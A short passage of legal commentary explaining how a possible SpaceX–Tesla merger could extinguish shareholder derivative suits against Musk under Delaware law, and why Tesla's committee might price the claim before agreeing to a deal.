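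A merger could also end the derivative suits. Under Delaware's usual rule, shareholders who give up their shares in a merger can no longer sue on the old company's behalf, and the claim passes to the new owner. If SpaceX bought Tesla, a company that Musk runs would own the claim against him. The suits could survive if Tesla were the buyer, or if a court found that the merger's main purpose was to end them. Tesla's committee therefore has good reason to put a price on the claim before it agrees to a deal, since shareholders could challenge the merger itself if they were paid nothing for the claim.
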